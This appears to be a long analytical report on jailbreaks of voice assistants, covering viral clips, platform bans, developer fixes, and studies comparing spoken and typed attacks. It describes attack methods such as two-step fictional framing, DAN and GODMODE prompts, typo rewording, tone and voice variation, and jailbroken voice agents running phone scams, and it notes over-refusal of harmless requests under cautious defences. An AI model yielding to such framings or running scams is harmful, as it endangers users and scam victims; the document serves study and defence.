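| Kind of prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
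|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading question | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Request for a radio script containing the claim | 50% | 45% | 0% |

With only 20 claims per cell, 5% is a single failure, so the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini means little. The jump for radio scripts is large enough to take seriously. (It is also the nearest thing to a public record of Gemini Live failing, though the testers asked for the scripts outright, which suggests a missing safeguard more than a jailbreak.)

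A recording of an assistant making a false claim would shock only listeners who knew the claim was false. Anyone who wanted to deceive people with it would remove every sign that an assistant had made it, so it wouldn't circulate as a jailbreak. Dangerous instructions pose a different problem, because a recording of a bomb recipe also teaches listeners how to build a bomb, and anyone who posts one under their own name risks getting into trouble.

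The public recordings are mostly romantic or sexual, probably more because such clips attract viewers than because of the strength of the safeguards or the tastes of users. Tastes do matter, since most of the private conversations that reporters have described are romantic or sexual too. But the public recordings would look much the same even if a sizeable minority of users asked for something worse.

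### Recordings carry proof, tutorials carry the method

A genuine recording shows that an assistant said something, but often not how the user got the assistant to say it. Futurism had the audio of ChatGPT rapping "WAP" and still had to ask Pliny how the jailbreak worked. A tutorial gives the steps but may not let the reader hear the result.

Far more people watch than learn. The first popular DAN tutorial drew well under a tenth of the views of the biggest early clip.

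Voice blurs the distinction in one respect. The recording includes the user's half of the conversation, so a clip of a short exchange also shows listeners how to repeat it. Any player who heard Loserfruit's question to Vader could press the button and ask it again, without a written prompt or guide. This works only when the clip contains the whole method. It doesn't work for half an hour of talk with a toy bear, or for a persona that the user typed into the settings beforehand.

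Copying a method also works less often than view counts might suggest. *PrompTrend* (2025) collected jailbreaks from online communities and tested them on language models. It reports success rates of 2.8% for methods from the group chat service Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. The study covered text rather than voice, but its low success rates are a reason not to count everyone who views a tutorial as a successful jailbreaker.

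DAN was probably an exception, since its users were mostly asking for something the model would readily do anyway.

### Where clips and methods travel

People used each platform somewhat differently in these cases. Recordings spread quickly on TikTok, where viewers' comments prompted new ones. On Xiaohongshu, Lisa Li posted both clips and tutorials, and her followers added their own guides. Reddit was better for written methods, which other users could revise line by line, and the original DAN prompt went through many versions there.

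Of the platforms, X was the least useful for learning a jailbreak method but drew the most attention from developers. Epic responded publicly to the Vader clips on X, and Jason Liu, an OpenAI engineer, reposted Husk's "seventeen" video there with a one-word expletive. Journalists also picked up the Pliny, Goodside, Jiang and Vader posts from X.

A live stream offers the best evidence while it is running, because the audience hears the question and the answer unedited. But most people see a clip made afterwards, which may leave out the setup, as may have happened with stableronaldo's stream.

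Much of the work on jailbreak methods happens in less visible places. Ryan Aliapoulios is a researcher at Open Measures, which tracks threats across social platforms. He told IT Brew in *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that people discover techniques on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on the messaging app Telegram. He also called X a gateway that often links to the others, but said this was more his interpretation than a finding from data. *PrompTrend* supports the part about Discord, where 42.9% of the jailbreaks in its collection first appeared.

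His account is about cybercriminals, though, and the voice cases don't fit it. Nobody seems to have sold a method, and several of the people who made the recordings gave their names.

### What the platforms did about jailbreak content

Reddit took the most drastic step in December 2025, when it banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 members, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The ban notice cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI developers.

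A more likely trigger was a complaint about images. A user had posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and someone replied with a deepfake that did so. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* reports that Reddit removed both posts after the magazine asked about them. Reddit's statement cited its ban on intimate images made without consent, but the notice cited a different rule, and neither outlet explains the difference.

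No report has surfaced of Reddit restoring the forum. PiunikaWeb reported that its members moved to Discord servers and decentralised sites. URLert, a service that scans web addresses for risk, lists one apparent successor that runs on Lemmy, software for hosting Reddit-style forums independently. The site ranks around 1.8 millionth in popularity on the web, so few people are likely to come across whatever it has preserved.

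Since 15 January 2026, X's terms have forbidden jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection that aim to override safety controls, and users who violate them can lose their accounts. Pliny was among the first to notice the change. The clause makes obvious sense for Grok, which runs on X, but it is less clear from PiunikaWeb's description whether it also covers someone who posts a recording of ChatGPT.

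Neither measure does much about voice clips. Reddit's ban removed a collection of written methods, but none of the nine episodes began there, as far as the coverage shows. The coverage also doesn't mention TikTok, Xiaohongshu or X taking down a recording of any of them. Moderators may reasonably see a clip of Darth Vader swearing as comedy.

### What each kind of response can stop

The developers' responses fall into seven kinds, and some companies used several at once.

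| Response | Example | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying nothing | OpenAI on the duet | Further publicity for the trick | The trick itself, unless the company also makes a quiet fix |
| Rewording the system prompt | Probably Epic, on "carcinogens" | One line of questioning, within minutes | New wordings, long conversations |
| Blocking a word | Probably Epic, on swearing | That word, however a user elicits it | Puns, insults, innuendo |
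| Adding a classifier | OpenAI's check on ChatGPT's voice | One category of output, even after the model gives in | Everything outside the category |
| Ejecting the user | Vader leaving the squad | Repeated attempts | A trick that works first time |
| Cutting off a business customer | OpenAI and FoloToy | That company's use of the model | Other companies' products on the same model |
| Shipping the behaviour as a feature | Grok's Unhinged persona | The need for adults to jailbreak | Harm to listeners who didn't choose it |

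Fixes aimed at a single example are the weakest, as a case from image generation shows. In May 2026, the British security firm Mindgard told OpenAI that a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt made ChatGPT produce gory and sexualised pictures. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says that Mindgard received an automated reply and easily got around OpenAI's attempt to block the prompt. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but small changes to the wording defeated those too. Users could get the same output with many wordings the developer had not seen, and Epic had the same problem with Vader.

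OpenAI's voice classifier is the most encouraging counterexample. When the company described it in August 2024, Willison told Ars Technica that he didn't think anyone would be able to trick the model into using an unapproved voice. No confirmed recording of a user defeating the check has surfaced. The classifier has an easier task than a filter for offensive speech, which has no list of permitted sentences to check against. It can reject any voice that isn't on its short list, whatever the attacker intended.

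Ejection works well against slow methods and hardly at all against quick ones. Someone who has spent half an hour coaxing a persona into flirting loses all that progress when the conversation is wiped, while a player with a one-line question about cigarettes loses only a few seconds. Pliny told VentureBeat, in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, that the hardest models to jailbreak were those with limited input, such as voice-only models, and those with strict filters that wipe the user's conversation, such as Copilot and DeepSeek. This is one expert's opinion, but it may help explain why Copilot Voice has no public jailbreak record.

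Combining several layers of defense can make jailbreaking take much longer. Davies found that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and he credited engineering work rather than smarter models. His team still broke every system it tested. But if a voice product's worst clips come from people passing the time, a jailbreak that takes seven hours would deter nearly all of those people.

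Tighter safeguards also inconvenience other users. A subscriber in *Advanced Voice Mode Limited* complained that ChatGPT had at first refused to discuss "Living Doll", an old *Twilight Zone* episode about a talking doll. Companies have to weigh complaints like this from paying customers against jailbreak clips that may embarrass them only briefly.

Companies can avoid this trade-off by selling the forbidden behaviour, which both OpenAI and Grok's developer have considered. In late 2025, Altman announced "erotica for verified adults" for that December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*. If such a feature covered voice, much of what DAN users got from ChatGPT would no longer count as a jailbreak for adults. But when OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026, sexual content was still among the main things it tested the voice model for. The feature would also depend on how well OpenAI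 verified ages, and age verification failed for both Grok's companions and Meta AI.

Outside pressure seems to affect how companies respond more than the kind of fix does. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after PIRG's report, Meta changed its assistant while the Journal was preparing its story, and Mindgard got its first serious response through the BBC. Epic is the exception because it answered players directly within hours.

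### What never reaches the public

Jailbreaks that are funny, quick and in English are more likely to become public. Funny clips spread more easily, and a quick jailbreak fits in a single clip. A slow one usually becomes public only if an organisation like PIRG goes through the whole conversation and writes it up.

The language bias is harder to measure. DAN's popularity in China became widely known elsewhere because the BBC and English-language outlets in Hong Kong and Shanghai covered it. Every other case in the tables reached the public through English-language posts or reports. Someone has very likely jailbroken a voice assistant in Hindi, Arabic or Portuguese, but the recordings may be on platforms that English-speaking reporters don't follow.

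Some users also prefer to keep quiet. Zhang and Lu report that after Li appeared in the foreign press, Chinese users criticised her for exposing a subculture to public attention. Some of them believed that publicity would make them lose their companions. Anyone who believes this has good reason not to post, and so does anyone whose method still works.

Security researchers have other reasons not to publish. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, and that most existing channels demand overly broad non-disclosure agreements. It proposes public reporting systems and, later, an independent clearinghouse to evaluate reports and pass them on. Without these, a researcher who finds a serious flaw can publish it, report it under a non-disclosure agreement or drop it, and only publishing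 leaves a public record. Researchers may also stop testing early. According to Nairametrics, Mindgard believed that further probing would produce worse images but stopped because of what it had already seen.

Even published material disappears. When Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the forum's page went with it, so anyone studying how methods developed lost a large archive.

Tests by journalists and consumer groups have a different bias. They concentrate on children, sex and household dangers because those worry their readers and members, and they rarely report how often an assistant behaved properly. NewsGuard's test is more useful for comparing products because it put the same 60 prompts to each assistant and counted the failures. No failure rate can be calculated from viral clips because nobody knows, for example, how many players asked Vader something rude and got a clean reply.

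## How voice jailbreaks compare with text jailbreaks

In May 2024, CISPA researchers tried to jailbreak ChatGPT's voice mode with short stories and counted how often the attempts failed, which viral clips can't show. They also read well-known text jailbreaks aloud to it, and these worked less often than asking the forbidden question directly.

### The experiment on ChatGPT's own app

*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* describes tests done on a phone because OpenAI offered the voice mode only in its app. The researchers placed a laptop about 10 centimetres from the phone in a quiet room and played questions in a computer-generated voice. They used 30 questions, five in each of six areas that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply answered the question. The team held about 1,000 conversations in ten days.

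The counts in this table follow from the published rates and the number of questions.

| What the laptop played | Forbidden answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 7 of 30 | 0.233 |
| The question with one of five text jailbreaks | 5 of 150 | 0.033 |
| The question inside one of three short fictions | 70 of 90 | 0.778 |

The paper's main result, a rise in success rate from 0.033 to 0.778, compares the fictional framing with the least successful alternative. The framing roughly tripled the success rate of simply asking, which anyone can do. However, the rate for simply asking is based on only seven answers, none of them about illegal activity or privacy.

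In the fictional method, the user describes an imaginary setting, gives ChatGPT a part in it, waits for the reply, and then makes the request. With one of the three fictions, this two-step version succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 60% when the user said everything at once. Leaving out both the setting and the character cut the rate to 30%. The same fiction worked just as well in Chinese.

The method worked best on fraud, with a success rate of 0.933, and worst on pornography, at 0.467. None of the public recordings shows an assistant planning a fraud, which is further evidence that the recordings reflect what people enjoy sharing more than what the safeguards fail to block.

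### Why text jailbreaks failed when read aloud

The text jailbreaks averaged 422 words and took 171 seconds to say, compared with 25 words and eight seconds for the fictions. A user can paste a prompt that long in a moment, but saying it means talking for almost three minutes with hardly a gap, because the app could treat a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn. In one example, ChatGPT began replying after the opening line and missed the forbidden question.

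The text jailbreaks' wording was apparently a problem as well as their length, since ChatGPT refused most of them even with a simple sum attached. Researchers from the same laboratory had already seen this in text. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, tested jailbreak prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March 2023 version and 0.671 on the June version, but only 0.103 on the November version, which also refused sums attached to the prompts. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

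The five prompts in the voice experiment came from that earlier research and had worked well on older models, but by May 2024 they might have failed in a text chat too. The experiment didn't include typing them into GPT-4o, so the 0.033 success rate is poor evidence that voice is harder to jailbreak than text.

It also isn't evidence about GPT-4o's own voice. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in mid-May but was still testing its audio features, so the researchers had probably been talking to the voice system from September 2023. That system was a cascaded pipeline. One detail in the results fits this explanation. The researchers tried the plain questions in three different voices and got identical scores in every area, as they would if the model never received the sound. (With five questions per area, identical scores could also be chance.)

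If The Decoder was right, the fictional method was a text jailbreak short enough to say aloud and would probably have worked just as well when typed.

### DAN and GODMODE, two text jailbreaks that spread by copying

The DAN prompt is the clearest example of how a text jailbreak spreads. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-collecting websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted from 803 accounts. Most accounts (632) posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

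The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families. The family that included the original DAN was the earliest and spread the most widely. In their data, it first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Small families lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 largest lasted 208 days and reached about seven sources, probably because people kept copying what worked.

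When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about illegal activity, it answered 5% of plain questions, 52% with an average text jailbreak, and all of them with the best one. Five of the jailbreak prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The increase was smaller when averaged across all topics, because the researchers' list of forbidden topics included legal opinions and political lobbying, which the models often discussed without a jailbreak.

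In May 2024, Pliny used OpenAI's custom GPT editor to make "GODMODE GPT", a version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in. Anyone who opened it could type a question without first copying in a jailbreak prompt. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), his screenshots showed ChatGPT swearing and giving instructions for making methamphetamine and napalm.

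Pliny announced it on X on 29 May. It spread there, Futurism reported on it, and OpenAI removed it within a few hours. OpenAI told Futurism that it had "taken action due to a violation of our policies", as quoted by BGR.

### Copying and repeating a method

A text jailbreak is much easier to copy than a voice jailbreak because people can paste exactly the same prompt, so any difference in their results comes from chance or their settings. When people speak the same prompt, their accents, pace and background noise also differ, and the system may mishear them.

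Voice jailbreaks are usually harder to copy than text prompts, unless they are short enough to fit in a clip, like Loserfruit's question to Darth Vader or one of the CISPA fictions. Many voice users also relied on text. Ayrin typed the description that created her AI boyfriend, and it was as easy to copy as any text prompt.

Some text methods can't be spoken. GODMODE screenshots show a question and answer with digits in place of letters, and Pliny has also hidden text in an image. That may be partly why he ranked voice-only models among the hardest to jailbreak. He told VentureBeat (2024) that GPT-4o, which later powered ChatGPT's voice mode, was among the easiest, so the difference probably came more from the lack of typed input than from the model's training.

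Spoken jailbreaks are also harder to repeat reliably, for the same reasons. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmful recordings worked less often when played aloud than when sent to the model as audio files. The paper treats this only as a pilot result because it lacks full trial counts. Most studies of audio attacks send files, so their success rates are probably higher than a person speaking to a phone would achieve.

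### What people ask for

Text jailbreakers have published far more dangerous material than voice jailbreakers. In April 2023, Fortune quoted a jailbroken ChatGPT's instructions for picking a lock and described a jailbreaker named Albert who had obtained directions for building weapons. Within two days of GPT-4's release, developers had got it to explain how to hack into someone's computer and to argue that Mexicans should be deported, according to Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*.

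Pliny's own jailbreaks differ in the same way. In May 2024, he showed off a text recipe for methamphetamine, and in September he posted an explicit rap from Advanced Voice Mode. He was presumably just as skilled in September, and he seems to have wanted to show what was new about each product. A recipe read aloud would have been much like the one he already had in text, while ChatGPT moaning and rapping was new.

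Text jailbreaks also produce plenty of harmless output. Albert liked how a jailbroken ChatGPT imitated Hemingway, although the ordinary version would do it too. The first jailbreak that Pliny posted for GPT-4o let it write explicit lyrics and attempt diagnoses from X-rays. One family of prompts in the collection required ChatGPT to swear in every sentence. When the researchers used one of these prompts to ask for a joint pain treatment, ChatGPT suggested chopping off the arms.

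The content of voice and text jailbreaks therefore differs mostly in the worst cases. The CISPA team got voice mode to answer 14 of 15 requests about fraud, so it could cause serious harm. But someone who wants a fraud plan can type the request into ChatGPT instead.

### How long a method lasts

GODMODE lasted a few hours because OpenAI could delete it from its own website. Methods that people remember or share on forums are harder to remove. DAN had been public for almost a year when the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 began refusing most of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues found that the DAN family had stopped spreading the month before.

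Even then, small changes to the prompts restored some of the jailbreaks' success. The best of the main jailbreaks succeeded 48% of the time on the November version, and adding random typos to 10% of the words raised the best result to 86%. Attackers usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's score. Pliny told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, none of his jailbreaks had been fully patched, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to make one work again. VentureBeat, however, wrote that OpenAI had patched the GPT-4o prompt.

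This may explain how DAN boyfriends could appear in voice mode four months after the November version. The model would probably have refused a long prompt copied from early 2023, but the safeguard had little to detect when a user set up the character in a few lines of their own wording.

Developers have not been consistently faster or slower to fix voice jailbreaks than text ones. Epic announced a fix for Vader's swearing on the morning of his launch, but no fix for ChatGPT's singing is known. Both kinds of jailbreak have become public within hours. Pliny posted his first GPT-4o jailbreak four hours after OpenAI unveiled the model, and the first Vader clip appeared less than 90 minutes after his launch.

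Developers use some of the same tools for voice and text, such as OpenAI's text moderation model. When Shen and colleagues added the developer version of OpenAI's moderation tool to GPT-3.5, it cut the best prompt's success rate by 0.431 but the average success rate by only 0.091. It was good at catching the most blatant output but missed most of the rest. A voice product that relies on the same kind of filter has the same gaps, and the filter also misses anything the transcript leaves out.

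### The harm that a voice adds

A voice adds little for someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions. It matters more when it is meant for someone else to hear, most clearly in phone scams.

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, connected GPT-4o's voice to a web browser and gave it instructions for five scams, including bank transfers, gift card fraud and the theft of email passwords. One researcher played a victim who believed everything the agent said. The team ran each scam five times on real websites and counted an attempt as successful only if the money moved or the login worked. Nine of the 25 attempts (36%) succeeded. A successful call cost less than $0.75 on average.

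The success rates for individual scams, from 20% to 60%, are rough because each scam had only five attempts, and two worked only once. The experiment also left out convincing a suspicious person, the hardest part of a real scam. But many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password or getting lost on a complicated website, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

Fang and colleagues used a text jailbreak in this experiment. GPT-4o sometimes refuses to handle people's passwords, so they put a standard jailbreak template in the agent's written instructions. The victim answered the phone but played no part in the jailbreak. Studies of users who jailbreak voice assistants by speaking to them therefore miss this risk, which is probably more serious than the one they examine.

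Other researchers have since built more complete systems. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, which combines a language model with speech synthesis and a telephone connection. In controlled experiments, ViKing extracted sensitive information at substantial rates. The paper also describes ScamAgent, which remembers the conversation and splits a harmful goal into smaller steps to get past safeguards.

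A voice can also cause harm through companionship. A flirtatious reply in a warm voice affects a lonely adult or a 13-year-old differently than the same words in text. The studies comparing text and voice jailbreaks don't measure this difference because they all score only the words of the answer.

### What defences cost

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, surveyed the research on audio jailbreaks and tested the main methods under the same conditions. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into speech and played them to ten publicly downloadable models. They also tested two defences, one using a separate classifier, VoiceShield, to check the audio before the model receives it and the other adding cautious instructions to the system prompt.

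| What the models received | No defence | VoiceShield | Cautious instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, plainly spoken | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Text-style jailbreak, spoken | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| Request inside a fiction | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Up to 20 tries with different voices and accents | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
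| Up to 20 tries with altered sound | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 0.171 | 0.307 | 0.461 |

The first six rows are attack success rates, and the last row shows how often the models refused harmless requests. The cautious instructions stopped most attacks, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. VoiceShield was less disruptive and stopped almost all text jailbreaks read aloud, but it barely affected an attacker who kept changing the voice.

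Fiction was far more effective than a text-style jailbreak, as it had been on ChatGPT's app two years earlier. Preparing and judging one fictional request took about 12 seconds, compared with about 75 seconds for the 20 tries with different voices. A person without software would need much longer to make 20 tries, so fiction is the more realistic method for them.

VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds to check each request. A check like this before every reply would add about 40% to GPT-4o's average response time of 0.32 seconds. Running the check while the model prepares its answer would avoid some of that delay. These timings depend on the researchers' hardware, and a large company could probably run the check faster.

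Feng and colleagues did not test commercial models or live voice products, which may have several layers of protection. They also used computer-generated speech and single requests rather than long conversations. Their results are more useful for comparing attacks and defences than for estimating how often jailbreaks would work on ChatGPT or Gemini Live.

### The same words, typed and spoken

Yu and colleagues compared text and voice jailbreaks directly by giving each model the same fictional framing in both forms. They tested GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni on three sets of harmful requests.

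| Model | Set of requests | Typed | Spoken, best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 520 requests | 44.4% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 300 requests | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 100 requests | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 520 requests | 86.2% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 300 requests | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 requests | 73.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 520 requests | 98.9% | 84.6% |
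| Qwen2.5-Omni | 300 requests | 76.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 requests | 93.0% | 86.0% |

Speech looks clearly more dangerous than text on GPT-4o partly because the researchers tested it in five styles of delivery, such as an authoritative or a warm tone, and reported the highest score, but tested the typed prompt only once. On the set of 520 requests, GPT-4o complied with 48.1% of the stories when they were spoken in a neutral voice, about four percentage points more than when they were typed. The rest of the gain came from choosing the highest-scoring tone after the tests.

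Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, complied with harmful requests less often in speech than in text. Yu and colleagues attribute this to instability in the model's audio processing. A model that misinterprets a harmful request may fail to answer it, which makes the model look safer even though it is no better at refusing.

Tone can matter by itself, though the evidence conflicts. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* kept the words the same and changed only the delivery. GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 15 of 95 cases (about 16%), compared with around 2% in the control conditions. Gemini 2.0's rate rose from about 3% to 21%. In a small test with human speakers, 25 of 60 recordings succeeded when the speakers were coached to sound panicked. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that an urgent tone made Gemini only slightly more likely to answer plain questions.

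The two teams used different questions, voices and judges, and any of these could explain the gap. Both teams still found some effect, and neither effect could occur in a cascaded pipeline. A speech-to-speech model therefore has a weakness that a text chatbot doesn't, but the size of that weakness is uncertain.

### Why text weaknesses carry over to voice

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain why voice and text jailbreaks should become more alike. "Alignment" here means how closely a model matches speech with text, not how well it matches human values. Developers train a speech-to-speech model to form nearly the same internal representation, the pattern of numbers it uses to work out its reply, for a spoken sentence and its typed version. The better this works, the more similarly the model behaves in both cases, including when it misbehaves.

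They also give a mathematical limit on the difference. Let δ be an upper bound on how much the internal representations of spoken prompts diverge from those of their typed versions (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical). Then:

|P(unsafe reply to speech) − P(unsafe reply to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

If a typed jailbreak works 90% of the time and δ is 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the spoken version must work at least 80% of the time. Once δ reaches 2, the limit is 1 and the formula no longer constrains the spoken success rate. Chen and colleagues estimated δ for attacks that had carried over to speech and found that it can fall below 2. This guarantees little, since a δ of 1 would still allow a difference of 71 percentage points. The formula is more useful for showing the direction of change as models improve than for predicting a success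 rate.

Their experiments give more practical support. They used a speech synthesiser to read text jailbreaks to recent models and compared the results with those of attacks designed for audio. The text jailbreaks did about as well as the audio attacks, and often better, even when the attacker could send only audio. An attacker therefore needs only a working text jailbreak and a program to read it aloud.

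Chen and colleagues call a cascaded pipeline the extreme case, because the model receives text either way and δ is zero. The CISPA experiment shows that this claim assumes the whole prompt arrives. If a voice system starts answering after the first pause, the model receives only the part of the attacker's prompt that came before it.

The "curse" also helps developers. The formula covers any kind of reply, including refusals, so a model that has learned to refuse a typed jailbreak should tend to refuse the spoken version too. Similarly, OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4o's refusals carried over almost perfectly from text to audio.

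### Whether the gap is closing

At the model level, the gap in effectiveness between text and voice jailbreaks is small and probably shrinking. A jailbreak story gets similar results from GPT-4o and Gemini whether it is typed or spoken in a neutral voice, and text jailbreaks now work as well as attacks designed for audio.

In ChatGPT, the gap between voice and text probably widened before it narrowed. While OpenAI kept releasing new text models, the voice mode stayed on a GPT-4o-era model, so voice users missed nearly two years of improvements in safety training. GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026 and did much better than it in OpenAI's own tests. No independent team has published a test of the same jailbreaks on ChatGPT's current text and voice modes.

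The new design may also remove an obstacle to reading a jailbreak aloud, because GPT-Live should be less likely than the old system to mistake a pause for the end of a turn. If it lets a user speak for three minutes without interrupting, long text prompts could become usable by voice again, although few people would want to read one out.

When GPT-Live passes a harder question to a text model, a spoken jailbreak has to get past both models, and the text model is the same one that answers typed prompts.
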